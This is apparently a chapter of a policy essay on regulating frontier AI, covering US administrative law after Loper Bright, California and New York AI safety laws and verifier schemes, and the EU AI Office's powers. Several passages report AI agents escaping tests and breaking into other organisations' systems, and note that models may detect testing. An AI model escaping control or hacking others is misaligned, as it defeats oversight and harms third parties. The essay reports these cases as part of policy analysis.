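Those signs count against any existing agency that tries to license frontier models under an old law. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, may act against "unfair or deceptive" practices under language dating from 1938. It could sue a company that lied about a chatbot, as it could for any other product. But requiring companies to get its permission before training a large model would be a new power over a very rich industry, and their lawyers would cite the AI licensing bills that Congress had failed to pass.

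An agency created for AI would be safer from legal challenge, because regulating AI would plainly be its job. But it would still need clear authority for its most drastic powers. If Congress told it to "set testing standards" and it ordered a developer to stop training, the developer could argue that Congress would not grant the power to halt a multi-billion-dollar project in such general words. The safest course is to list the powers to refuse, suspend and recall in the statute. An office that only tests models with the developer's agreement faces much less legal risk. When the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright*, a researcher at George Mason University told FedScoop that the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute appeared to have support in a 2020 law on AI research.

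The major questions doctrine came up again in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a case about tariffs President Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency law that lets a president "regulate" importation. The justices held by six votes to three that the law does not authorise tariffs, but only Roberts and two others relied on the doctrine. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues thought ordinary reading of the text was enough. Roberts added that the doctrine has no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), he thought courts should be wary when a president cites an emergency to take over powers that belong to Congress.

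Only three justices joined that part of the opinion, so it does not bind lower courts as a majority's view would. It still matters for AI, because officials might well describe a dangerous model as an emergency, or as a matter of competition with China. The 1977 law mentions "licenses" but not tariffs, so a president would have a stronger legal basis for using it to restrict AI exports to foreigners than for using it to impose tariffs. But the law covers only property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, so it would not normally cover an American company's model sold to Americans.

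### How much Congress may give away

A clear grant of authority can still be unconstitutional if it is too broad. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may leave decisions to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The test has been easy to pass. The Supreme Court has struck down a delegation for lacking such a principle only twice, both times in 1935.

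*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) concerned a decision much like the one an AI agency would face. Congress had told the EPA to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. Truckers and others objected that this did not tell the agency how much pollution was too much. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed, but held that Congress did not have to specify the amount. He added that Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power, and substantial guidance for standards that affect the whole economy. On this reasoning, Congress could probably let an AI agency choose the tolerated level of risk, as long as the law named the harm and the purpose. A law telling the agency to regulate AI "in the public interest" would be more vulnerable, although the Court has upheld wording nearly as loose in broadcasting law.

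Critics of delegation hoped the Supreme Court would tighten the test in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for poor and rural users. Each quarter the commission sets the rate at which telecommunications companies pay into the fund, and a private company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, estimates how much the fund needs. A federal appeals court struck the scheme down because it combined a broad grant of power to the commission with reliance on a private company, without deciding whether either was unlawful alone.

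The Supreme Court reversed, six to three. Kagan's majority opinion found that the statute limits the commission adequately, because "sufficient" funding means enough for the programmes and no more, as Weil's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation Challenge* (2025) explains. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, a critic's account, complains that self-interested industry insiders run the private company. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund* stresses that the test still requires Congress to make clear both the general policy and the limits of the agency's power, so that courts and the public can tell whether the agency has obeyed.

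The part of the ruling on private bodies affects the private regulators that Clark and Hadfield proposed and any law that relies on independent verification organisations. The justices accepted the private company's role because it gave recommendations and the commission made the decisions. The fund's critics objected that the commission almost always accepts the company's numbers, but the majority thought it was enough that the commission could reject them.

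An AI law could let a private verifier test a model and report that it had passed, while a federal official signed the permit. A law that let the verifier write the standard, judge the model and issue a binding refusal, with no appeal to the government, would run a serious risk of being struck down. Clark and Hadfield's scheme falls between the two, since its licensed regulators would devise their own binding requirements. Congress could reduce the risk by having the agency approve each regulator's rulebook and hear appeals, though the agency would then need more expert officials.

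### Review of technical judgements

Judges are much more lenient once the agency is acting within its powers. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. Nobody could know this, since no permanent store existed. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption because the commission had been open about the uncertainty and had made cautious assumptions elsewhere, and because the justices thought courts should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

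Almost all of an AI agency's judgements would be predictions, such as how soon amateurs will be able to use a capability, or whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well afterwards. *Loper Bright* did not change the courts' leniency towards agency predictions, as JD Supra's *The Loper Decision & Future of AI Regulation* points out in playing down reports of the regulatory state's death. Tech Policy Press' *The End of Chevron Deference Risks Stifling AI Regulation* warns that judges will have to analyse technical details beyond their competence. They will have to when the meaning of a statutory term such as "training" depends on those details, but should have to less often when the dispute is over what a test showed.

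*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows the limits of this leniency. The EPA's plan to cut smog that drifts across state lines set emissions limits that assumed 23 states would take part, but lower courts then blocked the agency from acting in 12 of them. A commenter had asked whether the limits would still make sense with fewer states, and the agency had not properly answered. Five justices blocked the plan while the lawsuit continued. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting with three others, doubted that the number of states had affected the EPA's calculations.

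A year later the Court was far more forgiving of an agency. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah after an environmental study of about 3,600 pages, and a lower court had faulted the study for neglecting the effects of extra oil drilling and refining. All eight justices who took part sided with the board, and the majority told courts to defer substantially to an agency's choices about what to study and how deeply. The law in that case requires agencies to study harm but not to prevent it, so judges would not necessarily defer as much to an order keeping an AI model off the market.

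*Ohio v. EPA* is the more useful warning for an AI agency. If the agency justified a testing rule by the total costs and benefits of testing 40 models, and a court then exempted 20 of them because their developers publish the weights, the agency would need to have already explained why the rule was still worth having for the other 20. Companies have a strong incentive to raise such questions in their comments, and with language models they can now raise thousands of them.

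### The same threshold under an open delegation

In another version of this example, the law defines a covered model as one trained with more than the number of operations "that the agency sets by rule". The agency must set that number at the level it judges necessary to cover models that could materially help someone kill large numbers of people. The agency sets the number at 10^25, and the company whose model was trained with 2 × 10^25 operations sues again.

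If a statute explicitly lets the agency set the threshold for regulating models that could "kill large numbers of people", a judge still interprets the statute independently, but the best reading is that Congress left the number to the agency. The judge then decides where that power ends. The agency could not use it to cover models that discriminate in hiring, since that is a different harm, and it would struggle to defend a threshold so low that it caught ordinary shopping software. Because the power to set a number is explicit, the major questions argument should fail, at least against the number itself. On nondelegation, "kill large numbers of people" is at least as definite as "protect the public health".

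The remaining issue is the agency's reasoning, and here the trial results matter. The agency can point to the 14-point gap and explain why better methods have made smaller training runs dangerous. The company would argue that only three of the 40 models the threshold covers failed the trial, so the agency should have tested for dangerous abilities directly instead of relying on computing power. That is a good policy argument, but the agency can probably defend the threshold by explaining that developers need a figure they can check before training begins, when there is no model to test. If the agency ignored the company's comment, it could lose.

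| The statute's wording | Under *Chevron* | Since *Loper Bright* |
|---|---|---|
| The agency "may raise" the figure | The agency loses, because the words are clear | The agency loses for the same reason |
| The agency "may adjust" it "to reflect technical progress" | The agency wins if its reading is reasonable | The agency wins only if the judge thinks its reading is the best one |
| The agency sets it, to cover models that could help cause mass deaths | The agency wins if it stays within the purpose and explains the number | The same |

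*Loper Bright* changes the legal test only in the middle row. Unfortunately a lot of legislation is written like the middle row.

### Old rules and new fines

Another Supreme Court ruling from the summer of 2024 would give newer companies more time to challenge an AI agency's rules. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 wanted to challenge a 2011 rule on debit-card fees after the usual six-year limit had apparently passed. The Court held that the six years begin when a rule first injures the person suing. A start-up founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a 2028 AI rule until 2041. Congress can prevent this by writing a short deadline into the agency's statute, as it did with the Clean Air Act.

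In *SEC v. Jarkesy* the Court held that anyone the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks to fine for fraud has a right to a jury trial. The commission had been trying such cases before its own judges. An AI agency that wanted to fine a developer for lying about a safety test would probably have to sue in an ordinary court, because the accusation is so similar to fraud. That would be slower, but members of the public, as jurors, would decide whether the company had deceived its regulator.

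### How agencies have fared since 2024

Counting agencies' wins and losses since *Loper Bright* would be misleading, partly because the administration that took office in January 2025 stopped defending some of its predecessor's rules. Individual cases are more informative, although a handful is too few to generalize from.

The Federal Communications Commission suffered the clearest defeat. Whether it can make internet providers treat all traffic equally depends on whether broadband is a "telecommunications service" or an "information service" under a 1996 law. Appeals courts applying *Chevron* upheld "telecommunications service" in 2016 and "information service" in 2019, after the commission reversed its position under a new administration. The commission switched back in 2024, but in January 2025 another appeals court held that "information service" was the best reading and struck down the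 equal-treatment rule. The Food and Drug Administration lost in March 2025, when a Texas judge held that a test a laboratory designs and runs itself is not a medical "device". In 2024 the AI Now Institute had cited the agency's rule on these tests as an example of what *Loper Bright* put at risk.

Agencies have also won cases. In September 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans, which is not known for siding with regulators, let the Labor Department set a minimum salary below which most office workers must get overtime pay. Congress had told the department to "define and delimit" the exemption, and the judges read this as an express grant of authority. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld, by seven to two, a rule treating some home-assembly gun kits as firearms, because the justices themselves thought the statute covered such kits.

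These results fit Bullock's prediction that the ruling would hurt agencies most when they stretched old laws to cover new technology. They are a reason to pass a new AI statute rather than reinterpret existing ones, and to grant the agency's authority explicitly rather than vaguely.

### Legislators or judges?

Supporters of *Loper Bright* say it restores the proper order, in which Congress makes policy and courts interpret what Congress enacted. Chief Justice Roberts argued that judges do not make policy when they interpret a statute, and that Congress can change the statute if it dislikes their interpretation. *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, published in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes the Court as reclaiming a basic judicial responsibility. Officials could no longer claim a new power based on an ambiguous phrase and expect the courts to accept it.

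Kagan, dissenting for three justices, accused the majority of making itself "the country's administrative czar", and listed the rules for AI among the things judges would now control. She thought many of the disputed phrases contain no answer for a judge to find. One law told officials to bring about the "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" at the Grand Canyon. Somebody has to decide how many sightseeing flights that allows, and reading the words more closely won't help. The same is true of how much risk is "unreasonable". Kagan preferred to leave such choices to an agency, which has experts and answers to an elected president, rather than to federal judges, who have no such expertise, don't answer to the president and serve for life.

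Kagan is right about who decides a particular case. When a statute is unclear, the ruling moves the decision from officials to judges, and Congress can take it back only by passing another law, which is hard to do. If an appeals court read "training" narrowly in 2027, the new Democratic majorities could vote to correct it, but they are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump. The New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence After the Chevron Ruling* argues that Congress knows too little about AI to write clear laws, so its rules will end up in court anyway.

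Since Kagan wrote her account of agencies, the Court has confirmed, in June 2026, that a president can dismiss the leaders of nearly every agency. This gives presidents more control over how agencies read their statutes, which strengthens her claim that voters can hold somebody responsible but weakens her claim that experts are deciding. Under *Chevron*, an AI agency's reading of "frontier model" might have changed with each president, as the meaning of "telecommunications service" did. A company planning a data centre that takes years to build might reasonably prefer a judge's reading that doesn't change, even if it is a bad one.

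Legislators sometimes leave laws vague on purpose. In *Chevron*, the justices suggested that Congress may have been unable to agree, and that each side had decided to take its chances with the agency. Senators who disagree about how much AI risk to tolerate can still pass a law against "unreasonable" risk, but since *Loper Bright* neither side knows whether the agency's experts or a judge will decide what that means.

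## State boards, offices and private verifiers, 2024–2026

State legislatures have passed AI laws while Congress has not, and they have more freedom than Congress in designing a regulator. *Loper Bright* governs how federal judges read federal statutes, and *Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the president's control over federal officials, so each state can still decide how much weight its courts give an agency's views and who may dismiss the agency's leaders. California and New York have used this freedom cautiously, giving officials information about frontier models but no power to block a release.

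### The board in SB 1047

California came closest to creating a regulator with real discretion in 2024, through SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety protocol, a way to shut the model down completely, and a yearly outside audit. They could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Developers would not have needed a licence, but the attorney general could have sued them.

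The bill first placed a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. Developers would have had to certify to it every year, under penalty of perjury, that they were obeying the law, and the division would have issued guidance and advised the attorney general on violations. Anthropic asked legislators to drop the division in July 2024, and they did in August. They kept the Board of Frontier Models, which an earlier draft had placed over the division, and enlarged it from five members to nine. The board would have been part of the Government Operations Agency.

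The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have chosen two each. The agency would have drafted the regulations, which would have needed the board's approval to take effect, according to the bill history at LegiPlex.

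From 2027 the agency could have changed the computing threshold with the board's approval, but the $100 million floor would have changed only with inflation. The dangerous model in the earlier example, trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, would have cost roughly $30 million in 2024, a fifth of Salvador's figure of over $150 million for a model of 10^26 operations. Lowering the computing threshold could not have brought that model under the rules, because its cost would still have been below the floor.

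Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules with a better empirical basis. The first objection is partly a complaint about the cost floor, which legislators had included to reassure start-ups. A board free to change both thresholds would have better addressed that objection, but would also have had far more power over small companies.

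### Recommendations in California, an office in New York

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of researchers, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Wiener's second bill, SB 53, drew on its recommendations. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, including the thresholds they use. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

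SB 53 lets each developer decide how much risk is tolerable, and the state can punish a developer for breaking its own rules or lying about them. If a developer's published threshold were 30 percentage points in a volunteer trial, the state could enforce only that threshold, no matter how many Californians preferred 10.

The bill also leaves legislators, rather than officials, to decide which companies it covers. The July 2025 version, two months before the final one, would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by rulemaking, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Under the final law, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions and sends the Legislature recommendations every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the definitions change only if legislators pass a bill and the governor signs it.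 That keeps the decision with people whom voters can remove, but a bill passed in the autumn of 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, and moving faster takes a two-thirds vote. The agency processes in SB 1047 and the July 2025 version could have been quicker.

New York gave its experts a more permanent office. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, and amendments in early 2026 dropped the ban and brought most of the text close to California's SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, though developers had to start registering in November 2026. It requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Penalties are up to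 $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York's act creates an office for frontier AI within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office receives developers' filings, publishes an annual report and can write rules to carry out the act, so officials can add details that would require a new statute in California. The department's head serves at the governor's pleasure, so New Yorkers can hold one elected official responsible. But neither state's law specifies how much risk officials should accept, and New York's office has no clear power to keep a model off the market.

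### How SB 813 lost its regulator

California's other bill originally dealt with how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. In 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney replaced that text with a plan to have private bodies certify AI models, much like the regulatory markets of Clark and Hadfield. In later versions, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) sets out, legislators gradually removed both the reward for developers and the public body in charge.

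In the first AI version, the attorney general would have designated "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have submitted a plan for keeping the risk from certified models "acceptable", covering weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and models that escape control. If a certified model then injured someone, the developer would have had an affirmative defence, so it could have defeated the victim's claim for compensation by proving that a private organisation had certified the model.

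The next version had the attorney general set minimum requirements and conflict-of-interest rules. It also weakened the defence to a rebuttable presumption, meaning a court would have assumed the developer took reasonable care until the victim proved otherwise, which is hard for someone without access to the company's records.

By January 2026 legislators had removed the presumption too. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version in which a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission would designate the verifiers. Later drafts moved the commission to a different agency and would have dropped it if another bill created a similar body for online safety. The final text had no commission and gave the task of designating verifiers to the Government Operations Agency. The Senate approved it by 37 votes to none on 30 August, and Newsom signed it on 9 September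 2026.

A proposed ballot initiative would create a stronger regulator. *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), from the Legislative Analyst's Office, describes an independent California AI Safety Commission with authority over frontier companies. Creating an agency by initiative has an unusual effect on accountability in California, because voters decide whether the agency should exist, but legislators normally can't amend the measure afterwards without voters' approval, unless the measure allows it.

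### What a designated verifier does

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law as signed. Under the law, an independent verification organisation is an AI auditor that the agency has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. To apply, an auditor must describe its staff's qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of control by the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for reasons including misleading reports, poor cybersecurity and conflicts of interest.

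The statute sets no pass mark. It requires the agency to check that a verifier can assess risk, but lets the verifier choose how to measure it. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, then report their findings to the Legislature. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, and those that do get no immunity. In a lawsuit, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The audit could help the victim if it listed a fault that the company never fixed.

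A companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more broadly. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls companies use to comply with state AI law must register first. A registered auditor may not review its own work or assign staff who, as employees of the audited company, had a major part in the audited work in the past 12 months. Members of the public can report misconduct. After giving an auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer it to the attorney general.

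The Legislature narrowed some of the safeguards before passing the bill. According to the drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars an individual from seeking or accepting such a job only while taking part in the audit, with no waiting period afterward.

| Law | Who decides which models or companies it covers | Who judges safety | Status |
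|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A state agency with the board's approval, above a fixed cost floor | The developer and its auditor, subject to lawsuits by the attorney general | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | The Legislature, advised by a state department | The developer, under its own published framework | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | The legislature, with a state office writing detailed rules | The developer, under its own published framework | Takes effect in January 2027 |
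| SB 813 | Developers, who choose whether to hire a verifier | A private verifier | State criteria due by January 2028, or May 2027 under the governor's order |

### Newsom's September order

Nine days after signing the two auditing laws, Governor Newsom of California issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), citing AI agents that had hacked other companies. The order moved the deadline for the verifier criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and the deadline for opening the auditor registry from January 2029 to 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029, because the statute sets that date. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, could withdraw the order and restore the later dates.

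The order also asked for advice on four possible changes to state law:

- placing designated verifiers inside the laboratories of large frontier developers
- having verifiers check the safety documents that developers file
- requiring a "kill switch" that verifiers test regularly
- adding loss of control to the incidents that developers must report

Newsom was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

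The resulting recommendations, which the state published in November 2026, go much further than SB 813. Officials would set baseline safety standards, and licensed verifiers would turn them into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could order a model halted at once if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would stay in force while the developer challenged it in court, unless a judge suspended it. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Gillian Hadfield, who proposed licensed private regulators with Clark in 2020, was one of four outside experts who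 advised on the report.

None of this is law. If legislators adopt it, California will have a state official who can switch a model off, about two years after its governor thought SB 1047 too strict for basic uses of AI. The proposed division of labour is better than SB 813's because elected legislators would authorise the standards and officials would answer for them, while private experts would do the measuring.

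### Who pays and who sees the results

SB 813 lets a developer pay its verifier at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This still leaves the conflict of interest that Clark and Hadfield acknowledged in their own scheme. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The November report proposes that state officials consider assigning verifiers to developers.

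Esther Duflo and three colleagues found good evidence for that idea in a pollution-control experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their emissions. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories then cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things together, so the effect of assignment alone is unknown. Repeating a measurement is also easier with smoke than with an AI model, which may detect that it is being tested.

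The public would see little of what verifiers find. Under AB 1405, the audit report goes to the company that commissioned it. SB 813 requires each verifier to report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but the verifier may redact trade secrets and security details and need not name the models that did badly. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, but incident reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries of them.

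At a hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared AI audits to audited financial statements, which he thought business could not work without, according to Citizen Portal. The new laws are weaker than the rules for financial audits. Listed companies must have audits and publish the results, and since Enron collapsed in 2001, a public oversight board has inspected the auditors' work. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from selling it other services.

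If a verifier approves a model that then causes a disaster, the victims can sue the developer, but suing the verifier would be harder. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that an auditor who is merely careless is generally liable only to its client. That case was about investors' losses, and a court might be more generous to people with physical injuries. The state has also protected itself politically, since both laws require it to announce that its lists are not endorsements. Voters could still blame the governor, whose appointee runs the agency, for designating a bad verifier, but they would have trouble knowing that it was bad.

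### Speed and expertise

Supporters of private verification would answer that a public agency with full powers is no use if it can't do the tests. McNerney and Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, presented the verifiers as a source of outside expertise on whether safeguards work as intended, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Clark and Hadfield had made a similar case for private regulators. A verifier can also replace an outdated test without the 45 days of public comment that a California regulation normally needs.

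The cost to the state is also low. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that running an earlier version of the auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, much less than it would cost to hire people to test frontier models. Verification also raises fewer legal problems than private regulation, because verifiers' conclusions are not binding under SB 813.

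These are strong arguments for letting private experts run the tests, but weaker ones for letting developers choose the verifier, because they apply just as well when the state chooses it and reads the full report. Speed is useful only if verifiers know what they are testing for, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature" because AI auditing still lacked objective standards. The Chamber is probably right about the standards, but an industry that opposes registering auditors until standards exist has little reason to write them quickly. SB 813 does at least require the agency to gather and publish criteria, but no company has to be audited under them.

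## The European AI Office and the British debate, 2024–2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission, the Union's executive, the power to order a dangerous model off the market. The Commission exercises this power through its AI Office. California's officials recommended the same power in November 2026. Britain, which left the Union in 2020, has a government institute that tests models only when developers agree.

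### An office inside the Commission

The Commission created the Office by its own decision in early 2024, before the AI Act was in force. Steptoe's *The EU AI Office is established* describes it as part of the administrative structure of a Commission directorate-general, the equivalent of a ministry. This makes it very different from an American independent agency. Its staff are Commission officials, its enforcement decisions are legally the Commission's, and the commissioner responsible for it is Henna Virkkunen, a former Finnish minister.

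National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but the Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from them and evaluate their models, including by appointing outside experts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* also lists access to source code among its powers. If the Office finds a serious risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

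A developer must notify the Office about its most powerful models and keep assessing their risks, but it can release a model without the Office's approval. The Office therefore has to find a problem before it can stop anything, and it has few staff to look for one. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* puts the staff at about 125, while a Commission official quoted in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* gave about 145. Only 35 to 40 of them supervise the most powerful models, and Dagens PS says the job probably needs more than 150.

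Scherer's 2016 warning that experts would be hard to recruit has proved accurate at the AI Office. EU pay scales are rigid, and AI companies pay far more. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecoms policy, but had not worked directly on AI safety.

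### The first four months

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. One set went to leading developers and covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

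The harder cases are the summer's escapes, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told Portuguese reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked full information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

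In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. Four months is too short to call this weak enforcement, because the Commission must be able to defend any penalty in court.

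It may also lose there, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the law, say this leaves Europeans unprotected during development. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a developer's loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Bloomberg's sources suggested a narrower argument, that the escapes were a failure of risk assessment. That argument seems stronger, at least where the escaped model was already on sale in Europe, because the duty to assess and reduce risk plainly applies to it. It is less clear what the Office could do about a model that its developer never sells.

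Access to models is another weakness. The New Indian Express reports that US export controls kept the EU from testing Anthropic's Mythos model for months, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, but they will not help if the model can't leave the United States.

### Who can move the 10^25 threshold

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 53. Elected politicians in the European Parliament and the Council, in which the national governments sit, wrote the 10^25 threshold into the Act when they negotiated the final text.

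*Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission, also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this by a delegated act, a binding measure that changes or supplements non-essential parts of an EU law. The EU's treaties reserve the essential parts for Parliament and the Council.

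To lower the threshold to 5 × 10^24, the Commission must first consult experts from the member states. It then adopts an act and sends it to Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object and can extend that by three more. Either can block the act alone, Parliament by a majority of all its members (361 of 720) and the Council by a qualified majority of governments. An absence in Parliament therefore has the same effect as a vote for the act. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law.

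Either the European Parliament or the Council can reject the Commission's threshold on its own. This gives them more control than Congress has over an American agency's rule, since Congress needs both chambers and usually the president's signature to overturn one. But neither Parliament nor the Council can amend the threshold. If members of Parliament preferred 7 × 10^24 floating-point operations, they could only reject the Commission's number and wait for another. Either institution can also withdraw the delegated power, which would freeze the threshold until both passed a new law.

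The instruction to follow the state of the art is as ambiguous as "technical progress" in the hypothetical American statute. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the aim is to keep singling out "the most advanced models", which is a reason to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. The legislators left that choice to the Commission, but can veto its decision.

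The Commission can designate a single model as posing a systemic risk without changing the threshold. It could do so, for example, if a developer used only 8 × 10^24 operations but its model did badly in the volunteer trial. It would have to consider criteria listed in the Act, such as the number of users and the model's access to tools. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally poses no such risk.

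The Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts, which can start this process by sending the Office a "qualified alert" that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete risk at Union level. The Commission may then demand information, evaluate the model, designate it as posing systemic risk, or do nothing. The Aduhelm case suggests that the panel would have more influence if the Commission had to publish a reply to each alert within a fixed time.

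### Developers propose how much risk is acceptable

The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks, but it does not specify how much risk may remain. The voluntary Code of Practice, drafted for the Commission by independent experts and published in July 2025, sets out how developers can assess and reduce these risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

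A signatory to the safety chapter writes a framework and gives it to the Office. For each main type of risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, the signatory defines measurable risk tiers, usually based on what the model can do. It explains why a model in a given tier would be acceptable or not, and leaves a safety margin for error. It commits to go ahead with a model only if the risks meet its own criteria.

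In the volunteer trial, the developer would propose the ten points. If it proposed 30 instead, the Office would have more options than California, which under SB 53 can only hold a company to its published framework. Signing the Code helps a developer show that it complies with the Act, but is not conclusive proof. The Office could ask for the reasoning behind the 30 points, run its own evaluation and conclude that the developer had not reduced the risk enough. The Commission could then require safeguards or restrict the model, and the developer could challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Commission may also write its own common rules if the Office judges the Code inadequate.

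The burden of proof falls on the regulator, unlike in drug law. To order safeguards against a systemic risk, the Office needs an evaluation that gives "serious and substantiated" grounds for concern. With about 40 people, it can't repeat every developer's tests. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complained that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. Building that capacity seems more urgent than setting a common pass mark, which is of little use if officials can't verify the scores.

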